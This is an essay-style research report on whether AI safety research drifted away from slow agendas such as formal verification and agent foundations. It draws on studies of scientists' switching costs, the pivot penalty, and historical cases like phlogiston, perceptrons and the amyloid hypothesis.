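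### Are specifications now the bottleneck?

People who verify software for a living often reply that proofs were only ever part of the problem. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove, how to model the system and what to assume. Their company sells this kind of expertise, but good independent evidence supports the argument.

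In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains that readers have to check whether the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. In about 38 of 290 cases, the code never states the paper's main result. One paper contains a claimed proof of a commutative algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and the missing code is no evidence that the papers are wrong. But a paper described as "checked in Lean" may not have had its main result checked.

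Even if a theorem is stated faithfully in Lean, a Lean proof of it doesn't show that the written argument is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that they didn't correspond. An AI that has to produce a proof Lean will accept can repair or replace a bad step along the way. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the written argument rather than just know whether the theorem is true.

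Software specifications have similar problems. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications in the CLEVER benchmark, and the benchmark's makers accepted every finding. These were short descriptions of small programs, written by people who knew that others would use them to judge proofs. People specifying an operating system or a hospital's software would have many more chances to make mistakes.

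Trying to prove a statement exposes some mistakes in it but hides others. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but accidentally lets the numbers be zero. That makes the statement false, so every attempt to prove it will fail and someone will probably notice the error. But if a specification requires too little, the proof gets easier and the mistake stays hidden. The faulty specifications in CLEVER tended to have this problem. Many didn't define what a program should do with unusual inputs, for instance, so a program that handled them badly would still pass.

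Xena describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's writer hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof worked, since a wrong entry in the list of groups would probably have made the theorem false. A definition of harm lacks this protection, because leaving out a danger makes it easier to prove that an AI is safe.

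Automating proofs could still save a lot of work on software, even if specification became the new bottleneck. On seL4, the design, code and first specification took 2.5 person-years, while the proofs and the tools for them took 20. If AI had done all the proof work, the project would have needed about a ninth of the labour. The actual saving would be smaller, because the team learned from the proof work that its specification needed hundreds of changes, and someone would still have to decide on those.

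AI can also help with specifications. The best agent in the CLEVER study wrote an acceptable specification for 98.8% of the problems, by the agents' own judgement. The agents also found the human errors. But each problem came with an English description of what the program should do, which the agents had to make precise. That is much easier than deciding what a company or a society should want from an AI system.

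A verified program can also fail because of something outside the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how testing a verified compression program with random inputs revealed a memory error in the Lean software that runs it, rather than in the program itself. ARIA's red team exists partly to find failures like this. Its call for proposals warns that specifications may be incomplete, and that the list of possible attacks may leave out real ones.

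### Did proofs about AI behaviour lose out?

The evidence that faster AI progress starved formal verification is stronger here. ARIA cancelled the organisation that would have trained AI systems with proven limits on their risk, and the projects that would have used such systems. The proofs that are easy to produce in 2026 don't replace either, because they cover mathematics and software. A proof that an AI will run a power grid safely also needs a reliable world model and a safety specification, and there is much less evidence that AI companies will supply these by default.

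Some of this work has survived at ARIA. The tools team is studying neural certificates, which are mathematical objects that prove something about a system and are much easier to check than to find. The classic example is a quantity, something like energy, that falls whenever the system is away from its resting state. Confirming that it always falls proves that the system will settle down, without having to predict its exact path. People used to find such quantities by hand, but researchers can now train a neural network to find one and use a small trusted program to check it. Ammann still hopes to apply the tools to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. A separate ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, funds mathematical work on the security of AI agents, according to Innovate UK Business Connect.

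Lack of time was only part of the reason for the cancellations. The second-stage application projects were due to deliver by the end of 2027, and even on Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast they would have kept at least 72% of their value. They lost far more if nobody was going to require gatekeepers, because a successful demonstration was supposed to persuade governments and companies to adopt gatekeepers. ARIA had decided that dangerous models would be widely available anyway and that agreement was unlikely to come in time.

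Both judgements might be wrong. Dalrymple originally argued that people dismissed safety guarantees because they thought them impossible or too slow, and that a demonstration would change their minds. ARIA cancelled the demonstration partly because agreement looked unlikely, but a working example could have made agreement a little more likely. Still, the 2024 plan had always needed several doubtful things to go right, and £8.4m spent on a safer grid controller wouldn't have done much to stop a race between AI companies.

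ARIA had evidence that AI models would soon do much of the technical work, and its bet on tools has worked so far, so it would be too strong to call the decision premature abandonment. But it had less evidence about modelling and specification, the parts that proofs about AI behaviour need most. Ammann has not ruled out another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

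## What makes scientists change fields, and what does the change cost?

Dropping a slow research agenda is a smaller mistake if researchers can easily return to it. Nobody seems to have measured how easily AI safety researchers change subject, but economists have studied this in other sciences, especially American medical research, which has good records of grants and papers. They use the term "switching cost" for what a researcher loses by changing subject, or must be paid to change. This cost seems to be high for established scientists, even when the new subject is close to the old one.

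### How much money does it take to move a scientist?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists apply for grants to study almost anything related to health. It also sets aside money for topics it chooses and invites applications. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these invitations to estimate what it costs to change a scientist's research direction. He compared the wording of each invitation with the summaries of a scientist's earlier papers, treating two texts as similar if both often used terms that are rare elsewhere.

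Scientists applied for funding mainly when the topic was close to their existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), similarity in the top 1% affected the decision to apply about 100 times as much as similarity at the 80th percentile. More money also attracted more applicants, but its effect was much smaller.

Myers then estimated how much more funding would make up for a less familiar topic. His unit was one standard deviation of similarity, which is a small change in practice. The article's online appendix gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. A project one standard deviation less similar would test a vaccine against an HIV-like monkey virus, again in rhesus monkeys. Myers estimates that the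 scientist would need four times as much expected funding to choose this project over the dengue trial.

Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. A $2.5 million grant with a 20% chance has an expected value of $500,000. A funder could quadruple that by raising the grant to $10 million or the chance of getting it to 80%.

The exact multiple is uncertain. The abstract of the 2018 working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year. In the published abstract, Myers wrote only that a small change takes "a substantial amount of funding in expectation". Dinerstein summarised the working paper in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019) and arrived at a premium of about 65%, far below fourfold. NIH staff told Myers that they often used the invitations to fill gaps in areas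 with few grants. Scientists may have avoided some of those areas because they disliked them, in which case part of the extra money compensated them for an unattractive topic rather than for the change itself.

Scientists who change fields may need new laboratory equipment, and a single piece often costs more than $100,000. This would hardly affect agent foundations researchers, who need little more than a whiteboard. But scientists who change fields also lose the use of specialised knowledge, and many prefer their own subject. Both of these deterrents probably apply fully to theorists.

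According to Dinerstein, the targeted grants raised the number of papers by 16 to 24%, but the papers did not appear in better journals. Myers concluded in the published version that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which might more than offset the extra cost of steering research.

However, Dinerstein reports that many researchers went back to their main interests when the award ended, typically after four years. This is a serious problem for a slow agenda, because a four-year grant may end before the agenda produces anything usable. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme ends in 2027, and if its researchers behave like the NIH's, many of those who came from other subjects will leave verification unless somebody else pays them to stay.

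### The pivot penalty

Researchers who do move tend to produce less influential work. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, a study that *Nature* published the following year, measured this for about 26 million papers from 1970 to 2015. They judged how far a researcher had moved by the journals that a new paper cited, compared with those cited in the same person's papers from the previous three years. If R is the list of citation counts for the earlier papers and r is the list for the new one, then

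pivot size = 1 − (R · r) / (|R| |r|).

Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cited journal A three times and journal B four times, while the new paper cites B four times and a new journal, C, three times. The numerator is 4 × 4 = 16, and each list has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the pivot size is 1 − 16/25, or 0.36. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions scores 0, and one that cites only new journals scores 1.

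Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The researchers call this decline the pivot penalty. They found it in 93% of the 154 fields they examined, and in most fields it has become steeper over the past fifty years.

The penalty might arise because weaker researchers pivot more. To test this, Hill and colleagues compared each paper with the same researcher's other work. Papers with the smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits, and those with the largest were 1.8 points less likely. The gap was 3.9 points, compared with 5.2 across all researchers, so differences between people explain only about a quarter of the penalty.

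Reputation explains part of the rest. A scientist who is well known in one field may be unknown in the next, and readers may overlook good work by people they don't know. When Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal, the penalty was only 28% less steep, even though the readers were the same. They also found a penalty outside universities, where academic reputation should matter less. The patents furthest from an inventor's earlier work added 29% less to a company's market value than the closest ones.

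The evidence suggests that the main problem is a lack of expertise. Papers with large pivots were more likely than others to combine earlier work in unusual ways, but they drew less on the combinations that specialists in the field already relied on. Papers by the researchers who moved furthest were underrepresented among the top 5% and even more so among the top 0.1%, so a few brilliant successes did not make up for the lack of expertise.

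The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) is a public review of the working paper by one anonymous evaluator, who praised the data but wanted more attention to the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also suggested other explanations for the penalty, such as slower rewards for pivots and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned measuring distance by journals rather than fields. Hill and colleagues had found similar results using a field-based measure and several time limits for counting citations, which answers some of these criticisms.

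Citations are also an imperfect measure of what matters for safety. A theorist who leaves a crowded subject to join three people working on a neglected one will probably be cited less because the field is smaller, but their work may still be more useful. The citation penalty for changing fields is therefore better evidence that the move is hard for the researcher than that it is bad for the world.

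### When events force researchers to move

Scientists choose most of their pivots, and some may move only because their old subject has run out of good problems, in which case their next papers might have done badly anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at pivots prompted by events that researchers couldn't control. Some researchers changed subject after findings they had built on turned out to be wrong or unreliable. Others moved into COVID-19 research when the pandemic suddenly made it urgent. Both groups made unusually large pivots, and both still suffered a penalty.

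The pandemic shows that scientists will move far from their earlier work under some conditions. The median pivot size in 2020 was 0.82 for papers about COVID-19 and 0.60 for other papers. Governments were also paying for the research, so the effect of money can't be separated from the effect of urgency, but the speed and scale of the response suggest that many scientists wanted to help.

This is probably the closest parallel to what short AI timelines do to safety research. People who believe an emergency is coming may leave subjects they know well without needing four times the money. But an emergency can only draw people towards work that looks useful in time, and nothing similar draws them back. If the forecast arrival of powerful AI moved ten years later, agent foundations research would become more valuable without seeming any more urgent.

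### What happens when a leading scientist is gone?

Some people might want to enter a field but stay out because of who already works there. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research.

Azoulay and colleagues took the papers that star scientists had published as senior author in the last five years of their lives, and used software to find other papers on the same topic as each one. They treated each of these groups as a small subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. They matched these with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive, and compared what happened next.

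Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Neither figure counts the star's own papers. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise.

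Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous person in the field. In line with this, more outsiders entered when the star had been more heavily cited. The stars had not been keeping them out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels in the five years before they died, and only three edited journals. Fewer outsiders entered where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or where the researchers left behind formed a tight group, although these comparisons are less certain.

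The outsiders did very well, which is probably compatible with the pivot penalty because the subfields were tiny, with about 76 papers each on average. A scientist could be new to one of them while reading the same journals as before, which Hill and colleagues would count as a small pivot. The outsiders were also a select group who presumably came because they had something to contribute. Both results would make sense if scientists can do excellent work in neighbouring subjects but struggle in distant ones.

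The recovery depended on who else was available, so a safety agenda would not necessarily survive or benefit from the loss of its leaders. Former co-authors wrote only about 11% of the papers in the average subfield. A 20.7% fall in their output therefore reduces the subfield's total by about 2%, while an 8.6% rise in everyone else's adds nearly 8%. If co-authors had written more than about 29% of the papers, the same percentage changes would have left the subfield smaller. If they had written 90%, its output would have fallen by about 18%.

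Slow safety agendas look much more like the last case. American medical schools and academic medical centres had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, many with grants they could turn to a new topic. Agent foundations has probably had fewer than 20 researchers. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields that are organised differently. Their example is pure mathematics, which has very small teams and is closer to agent foundations than medicine is.

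Leaders can also discourage people by expressing doubt about their own field. When the heads of MIRI said that alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time, outsiders could have taken this as a chance to try something different or as expert advice to stay away. The study of star scientists can't show which reaction is more common, because those scientists hadn't lost faith in their subjects.

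### Is it easier to move at the start of a career?

Students have less to lose by changing fields than professors do, because they have no laboratory and little reputation, and will have to learn a subject anyway. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analyses 171,347 applications for doctoral programmes at a large American university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. Many of these changes were modest, such as from electrical engineering to computer science.

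Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between two subjects by how differently researchers write about them. They then compared applicants to the same programme in the same year, controlling for grades, test scores, the rank of their previous university and other differences. Changing subject by an average distance lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%, a relative fall of 5.3%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale would have about the same effect.

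Students who changed subject took longer to finish. At any given time, those who had made an average-sized change were 10.7% less likely to graduate than similar students still enrolled who hadn't changed. They published about as many papers as other students, their papers were cited about as often, and they were no more likely to produce exceptional work.

These setbacks seem small next to the ones that established scientists face, though the studies measure different things and nobody has put them on a common scale. The results also come from a single university. Xiang and colleagues don't claim that changing subject caused the slower graduation, since people who like novelty may be more likely both to change subject and to leave a programme. But the university had already rejected the applicants who seemed least likely to cope, so changing subject may do more harm than the results for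 enrolled students suggest.

A recommendation from someone in the new field may remove much of the disadvantage at admission. The disadvantage was about three quarters smaller for applicants with such a referee. This difference was not statistically significant with the main measure of distance, but it was with both alternatives. If the effect is real, a slow agenda needs a few established researchers partly because they can vouch for newcomers. Without them, students would have no one to teach them and would find it harder to get in.

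### Newcomers and the balance between agendas

AI safety is growing so fast that the choices of newcomers probably matter more than switching by existing researchers. Technical safety research grew from about 300 people in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, so at least half of the 2025 researchers had joined since 2022.

Suppose that 60 of the original 300 had worked on slow agendas, and that only 5% of the 300 newcomers chose them. The slow agendas would have grown to 75 people, but their share would have dropped from 20% to 12.5%. Without newcomers, the same drop would have required more than a third of the 60 to leave, which is much less likely because established researchers are reluctant to change subject.

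Funders can therefore also change the balance without persuading anyone to switch. In the same example, slow agendas would have kept their share if 20% of newcomers had chosen them. That would have required 45 more newcomers to choose them. The main expense would be training these researchers, which takes time as well as money.

Advice to newcomers is unusually important. A slogan such as "work on what will matter within two years" may barely affect a theorist with ten years' experience, but it could decide what new graduates study. By the time the field wants more theorists, some of those graduates will have specialised in something else, and moving them will cost more than recruiting them at the start would have.

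### Can a team be put back together?

Research on interrupted grants suggests that even a short funding gap can permanently break up a team. The Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* describes a study of laboratories whose main NIH grant was renewed late. When a laboratory had only one NIH grant and the gap lasted 30 days or more, its graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were more likely to end up with no recorded job anywhere. The researchers found no such effect in laboratories with more than one NIH grant, which could move money around until the renewal arrived.

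The funder in these cases had decided that the work deserved to continue, but the laboratories lost people because of the delay. The study relied on American tax and census records, so some of those who disappeared from the data may have taken jobs abroad, though they had still left the team.

A deliberate closure is a bigger shock than a late payment. But the former members of MIRI's agent foundations team who carried on with small grants are preserving its knowledge, and that may matter more than keeping the organisation together, because researchers who never left the subject don't have to switch back to it. Someone who now tests models for a company would be harder to bring back, because they would have to give up a new salary and new colleagues and catch up on what they had missed.

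People can leave a subject gradually if they have money that isn't tied to it. Physics Today describes how the physicist Mark Raizen gave up more than a decade of work on cold atoms around 2001, although he had funding, a reputation and friends in the field. He could do it because his professorship came with unrestricted money and his new work needed no expensive equipment. He thinks the safest way to change subject is to phase out the old one while adding the new. Raizen also had a secure job, and job security affects how people respond to long grants. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) found in a survey experiment that longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks.

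An organisation could keep two or three people on a slow research agenda while the rest move to something urgent. Those who stayed would make little progress on their own, but they could train newcomers and keep track of what had already failed. Without them, restarting the work from old papers would probably take much longer.

### How well do these findings fit AI safety?

Safety researchers may find it easier to move than the scientists in these studies. The field is young, so many of its members have already changed subject at least once, and few have spent thirty years building a laboratory. They often work for companies or small non-profits that can change direction in months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction in 2025, and nobody had to apply for a new grant.

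Hill and colleagues found that the pivot penalty was slightly weaker for people early in their careers but still strong, so youth probably helps only a little. The distance of the move probably matters more. The DeepMind team kept working on the insides of the same kinds of model, with many of the same skills, so it could return to ambitious interpretability without much retraining. A mathematician who moves from theories of agency to testing chatbots, or the other way, needs new skills and has to read different papers. Dropping agent foundations is therefore harder to reverse than dropping ambitious interpretability.

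AI tools may be reducing the penalty for changing fields. Large pivots seem to go badly mainly because newcomers lack a specialist's grounding, and a good AI system can explain a field's standard methods, find the relevant papers and point out common mistakes. In formal verification, it can also write many of the proofs. Hill and colleagues measured the penalty in science using papers published by 2020, before such help existed.

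Some evidence suggests that AI has so far drawn scientists towards established subjects. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports on a January 2026 study of 41 million papers, in which James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues found that AI tools favoured well-tried fields over new ideas. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, and their careers advanced faster, though this may be because productive scientists adopted the tools sooner. The models of late 2026 are also far more capable than any those scientists used. But if AI helps most where there is already plenty of data and literature, it will make joining a large agenda easier than joining a small one.

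AI also can't remove every barrier to changing fields. It may teach a newcomer what specialists know, but it won't make them like the subject, give them a reputation in it or pay their salary. If switching became easier, it would be easier to leave a slow agenda as well as to return to it. Agendas with good records would gain the most, because a newcomer with an AI assistant can learn from a written proof or a description of a failed attempt, but not from what a former researcher never wrote down.

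## What was lost when one research approach displaced another?

When researchers leave a subject, some of what they know goes with them. A field that changes direction can also lose questions and explanations it once had. The historian Thomas Kuhn made this point in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used "paradigm" for the methods, standards and model solutions that scientists in a field share, and argued that a new paradigm can fail to explain some things that the old one explained. Philosophers call this Kuhn loss.

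### What chemists lost with phlogiston

Most eighteenth-century chemists thought that everything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Is water H₂O?*, they thought metals contained it too. In their theory, a metal heated in air lost its phlogiston and became a powder called a calx. Heating the calx with charcoal put the phlogiston back and produced metal again.

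Antoine Lavoisier argued instead that burning things take in oxygen, which explained why a calx weighs more than the metal it came from. But chemists who accepted this could no longer explain why metals have so much in common by saying that they all contained phlogiston. Lavoisier treated each metal as a separate element and had no particular reason to expect them to resemble one another. Physicists found a better explanation around 1900, after the discovery of the electron: all metals contain electrons that can move freely.

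Kuhn wrote that chemistry lost "some actual and much potential explanatory power" through Lavoisier's reform. *The Kuhn-loss Thesis and the Case of Phlogiston* quotes this but argues that such losses happen when a subject first becomes a proper science, not when a mature science changes. Even if that is right, AI safety could still suffer such losses, because its researchers still disagree about basic concepts and methods.

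The philosopher Hasok Chang doubts that the evidence of the time clearly favoured Lavoisier. Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* lists some of Lavoisier's mistakes. Lavoisier thought the heat of a fire came out of oxygen gas as it stopped being a gas, but gunpowder burns without air because its oxygen is in a solid ingredient. He also thought all acids contain oxygen, but hydrochloric acid doesn't. In 1784 the chemist Henry Cavendish kept the phlogiston theory, judging that it explained everything "at least as well" as Lavoisier's. Chang concludes from this period that science makes more progress when a field keeps several rival systems going, a view Kusch (2015) discusses in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*.

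It is hard to say how much harm the loss did. *Lost in Innovation*, a forum post inspired by Chang's work, claims that dropping phlogiston delayed chemists' understanding of energy and electrons by decades. But nobody could detect electrons in 1800, so a chemist who kept phlogiston would have had a promising idea but no way to test it.

### Did one book end neural network research?

The best-known example in AI is neural networks. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify patterns from examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines could and couldn't do. According to the usual story, the book stopped neural network research until the 1980s.

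One of the limits described in the book has a short proof. A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total is above a threshold, θ. Suppose it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with weights a and b. It should switch on only when exactly one input is 1.

- If both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the perceptron must stay off, so θ ≥ 0.
- If one input is 1, it must switch on, so a > θ and b > θ.
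- If both are 1, it must stay off, so a + b ≤ θ.

The second condition means that a + b is more than 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, a + b is also more than θ. This contradicts the third condition, so no choice of weights will work.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third switches on if the first is on and the second is off. Researchers in the 1960s knew that extra layers helped, but didn't have a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert thought adding layers would be sterile, but this was an "intuitive judgement" that they had not proved.

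The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, and shows in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) that two of the three main American groups had given up on neural networks before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group had run into trouble with its neural network machines, and was successfully using its learning rule in antennas and telephone systems. A group at SRI, a research institute in California, moved to robotics when the money for its machine ran out in 1966.

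Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons, but he was short of money too. His main funder, the Office of Naval Research, gave grants of about $40,000 to $50,000. ARPA (now DARPA) could give a project millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and rules. Marvin Denicoff of the naval office told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. Congress then required military research to have a direct military use, and a colleague recalled that Rosenblatt's remaining grants "melted like summer snow". He died in a boating accident in 1971.

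Olazaran describes *Perceptrons* as the last push against neural network research. The book mattered because people took its proofs about single-layer machines to apply to all neural networks. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that this interpretation was a result of the rise of symbolic AI. He attributes the outcome to power and persuasion, and denies that either side had the better technical case. That seems too strong, since the lack of a method for training multilayer networks was a good reason for doubt. It was also a reason to keep looking for one, but by 1970 very few people had the money to do so.

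A small number of researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Teuvo Kohonen and Kunihiko Fukushima, kept working on neural networks through the 1970s. Many were in Europe or Japan, and they tended to work closer to neuroscience and psychology than to AI. The field revived in the 1980s, nearly 20 years after the book *Perceptrons* (1969), when researchers began to use backpropagation to train networks with several layers. Backpropagation works out how much each connection contributed to an error. The field had failed to retain this method. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates its first version to 1963, six years before the book, and counts two later reinventions.

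Networks with many layers were not widely accepted until the 2010s, a delay Hooker blames largely on hardware. Ordinary processors of the time executed instructions one by one, while neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications that can be done at once. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be well suited to this. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers did the same with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

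The gap in funding therefore probably delayed neural networks by much less than 40 years. With more money in the 1970s, backpropagation might have come into general use a decade earlier, but researchers would still have had to wait for the chips. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy* similarly argues that neural networks 20 years earlier would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. Progress in agent foundations, by contrast, doesn't depend on new equipment, so if nobody worked on it for 15 years, it would probably end up close to 15 years behind.

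### What did deep learning displace?

Deep learning, the modern form of neural networks, then drew people away from other methods. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Symbolic AI had benefited earlier, since its programs ran well on ordinary computers and its researchers had convenient programming languages in Lisp and Prolog. Neural networks benefited later, once graphics chips were cheap.

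An early advantage can be hard to reverse. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so designers optimise it for methods that are already popular. For example, capsule networks, which researchers designed to handle rotated objects in pictures better, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips that most AI researchers use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that concentrating on methods that suit current hardware can also speed up progress, as it did for deep learning.

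Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tried to measure how varied the field still was. They used software to sort AI papers from a large online archive, up to August 2020, into more than 500 topics. One of their three main measures of diversity is

D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ, summed over every pair of different topics i and j.

Here pᵢ is topic i's share of the research, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between two topics, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose two topics are at a distance of 1. If each has half of the research, D is 0.5, counting the pair in both orders. If one has 90%, D falls to 0.18. If the shares are equal but the topics are closer, with a distance of 0.2, D is 0.1.

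On this measure and one other, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. The third measure, which ignores how much research each topic gets, levelled off earlier. Some checks showed a slight decline at the end of the period. These results are better evidence that AI research had stopped broadening than that it had become narrow.

Topics linked to symbolic methods lost share, but 60% of the AI papers in the data appeared after 2018, so the number of people working on those topics may still have grown. Klinger and colleagues also admit that some diversity may be unhealthy, for instance if academics keep using old techniques because they lack the skills or computers for new ones.

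Companies seem to have contributed to the pattern. Their papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers but attracted about twice as many citations. They were still cited more after Klinger and colleagues controlled for subject and year. Some of the most prestigious American universities, which often work with companies, also published on a narrow range of topics. Klinger and colleagues cite an economic model in which competing firms race towards whatever research pays soonest and neglect research with larger long-term benefits. Belief in short AI timelines could have a similar effect on safety research, even among people who don't care about profit.

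Nobody has measured what was lost by concentrating on deep learning. So far, that choice seems to have worked well for making AI more capable. Klinger and colleagues listed deep learning's weaknesses, such as trouble with unfamiliar situations, as reasons to keep alternatives alive, but it has since advanced much further than most people expected. Some older techniques have also returned in combination with it. AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016, used a traditional search method alongside neural networks. Automated theorem proving, one of the symbolic topics, is now thriving because AI can write proofs for proof assistants to check.

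The loss to safety could be larger. A program with explicit rules is easier to inspect than a neural network, so ambitious interpretability and guaranteed safe AI are partly attempts to regain an advantage that symbolic AI had from the start. However, nobody knows whether symbolic methods could have produced systems as capable as today's.

### Were rivals to the amyloid hypothesis starved of money?

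In Alzheimer's research, people still disagree about how good the winning idea was. This was the amyloid hypothesis, the idea that the disease results from a build-up of amyloid-beta, a protein fragment, in the brain. There were good reasons to believe it. In *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, Yassine (2026) recalls that about three decades ago researchers found mutations that cause inherited forms of Alzheimer's, and that these pointed to amyloid. Amyloid was also an attractive target for drugs, and doctors later learned to measure it in living patients.

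The case that the amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease crowded out other ideas rests largely on interviews. The journalist Sharon Begley spoke to more than two dozen scientists who said believers in the hypothesis had obstructed their work for decades. SP Foundation's *The maddening saga of how an Alzheimer's cabal thwarted progress* (2019) reproduces her report. One researcher, Neve, wanted to study how neurons die. She said an NIH official told her to collaborate with "the amyloid people" or get no more grants from his institute, and she eventually left the field. Another, Daniel Alkon, thought research would be 10 to 15 years further ahead if amyloid hadn't been so dominant. But Begley chose people whose ideas had lost out, and Alkon had founded a company to develop his own treatment.

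Spending figures give partial support. *Alzheimer's II*, a blog post, quotes a 2022 article that found the NIH spent about $1.6 billion that year on projects that mention amyloids, roughly half of its Alzheimer's budget. That is a large share for one idea, but the rest went to projects that don't mention amyloids, and a project can mention them while studying something else. The blogger adds that amyloid and inflammation, supposedly rival explanations, may each make the other worse.

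*Infectious hypothesis of Alzheimer disease* reports that only a negligible part of a $2.3 billion NIH budget went to studying whether microbes contribute to the disease. It suggests this was because very few Alzheimer's researchers are trained in microbiology. If so, the difficulty of moving into a new field may have limited this research as much as any hostility from its opponents.

Defenders of the hypothesis can cite two antibody drugs that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, which regulators in several countries have approved. *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes. Here's Why* (Cassella, 2026) describes evidence that new drugs modestly slow decline in the early stages. But in April 2026 Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect* announced a review of 17 trials of seven antibodies, with 20,342 participants.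 The review concluded that the effect on patients' mental abilities was trivial and that researchers should try other mechanisms.

Healthed's *Cochrane finds Alzheimer's drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review* reports that critics objected that only two of the 17 trials tested the approved drugs. This is a strong objection for a patient deciding whether to take lecanemab, because the average includes failed drugs that nobody sells. It is weaker as a defence of the research programme, because the programme also spent money and time on the drugs that failed.

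*The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, a 2026 opinion article, notes that treatments aimed at other targets have failed too. They may have failed because the ideas behind them were wrong or because those ideas had received less basic research. The article also argues that once regulators had accepted amyloid removal as a sign of benefit, companies had a reason to prefer drugs that removed amyloid. A measurable stand-in for success can attract research for years before anyone knows whether it tracks what matters. DeepMind's interpretability team had the same problem, on a much shorter timescale, with its scores for sparse autoencoders.

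The field has now broadened. Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?* (2022) describes growing attention to ideas that scientists once pushed aside, and *The next frontier for Alzheimer's drugs* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that drug developers are turning to another protein, tau. The field took about 30 years after the genetic discoveries to recover. Alkon's 10 to 15 years is the most specific estimate of the loss, but it will be hard to test unless one of the neglected ideas leads to an effective treatment.

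The amyloid hypothesis could be partly right and still have received too much of the money for Alzheimer's research. Similarly, testing current models could be the most useful single activity in AI safety research, and it could still be a mistake to let all other research shrink until nobody could restart it.

### A case where leaving was right

These histories are misleading if people remember only the abandoned ideas that later succeeded. Neural networks are famous because they came back, while most approaches that failed and never recovered have been forgotten. Denicoff told Olazaran that he had often heard researchers say they would have succeeded with "just one more million dollars". Some of them may have been right, but a funder who believed them all would have had no money left for new work.

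Lisp machines are a counterexample. They were computers built to run programs written in Lisp, the favourite language of symbolic AI researchers. Researchers at MIT built the first ones, and companies such as Symbolics sold them in the 1980s. In 1981, Japan announced a bigger project, a ten-year, $850 million effort to build a new generation of computers, including machines designed for logic programming.

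The number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years, so the next generation of general-purpose chips quickly erased any advantage of a special design. According to Computer History Wiki's *LISP machine*, the makers of custom hardware couldn't afford to improve it that fast, and its extra speed stopped being worth the extra price. Symbolics was in crisis by 1987.

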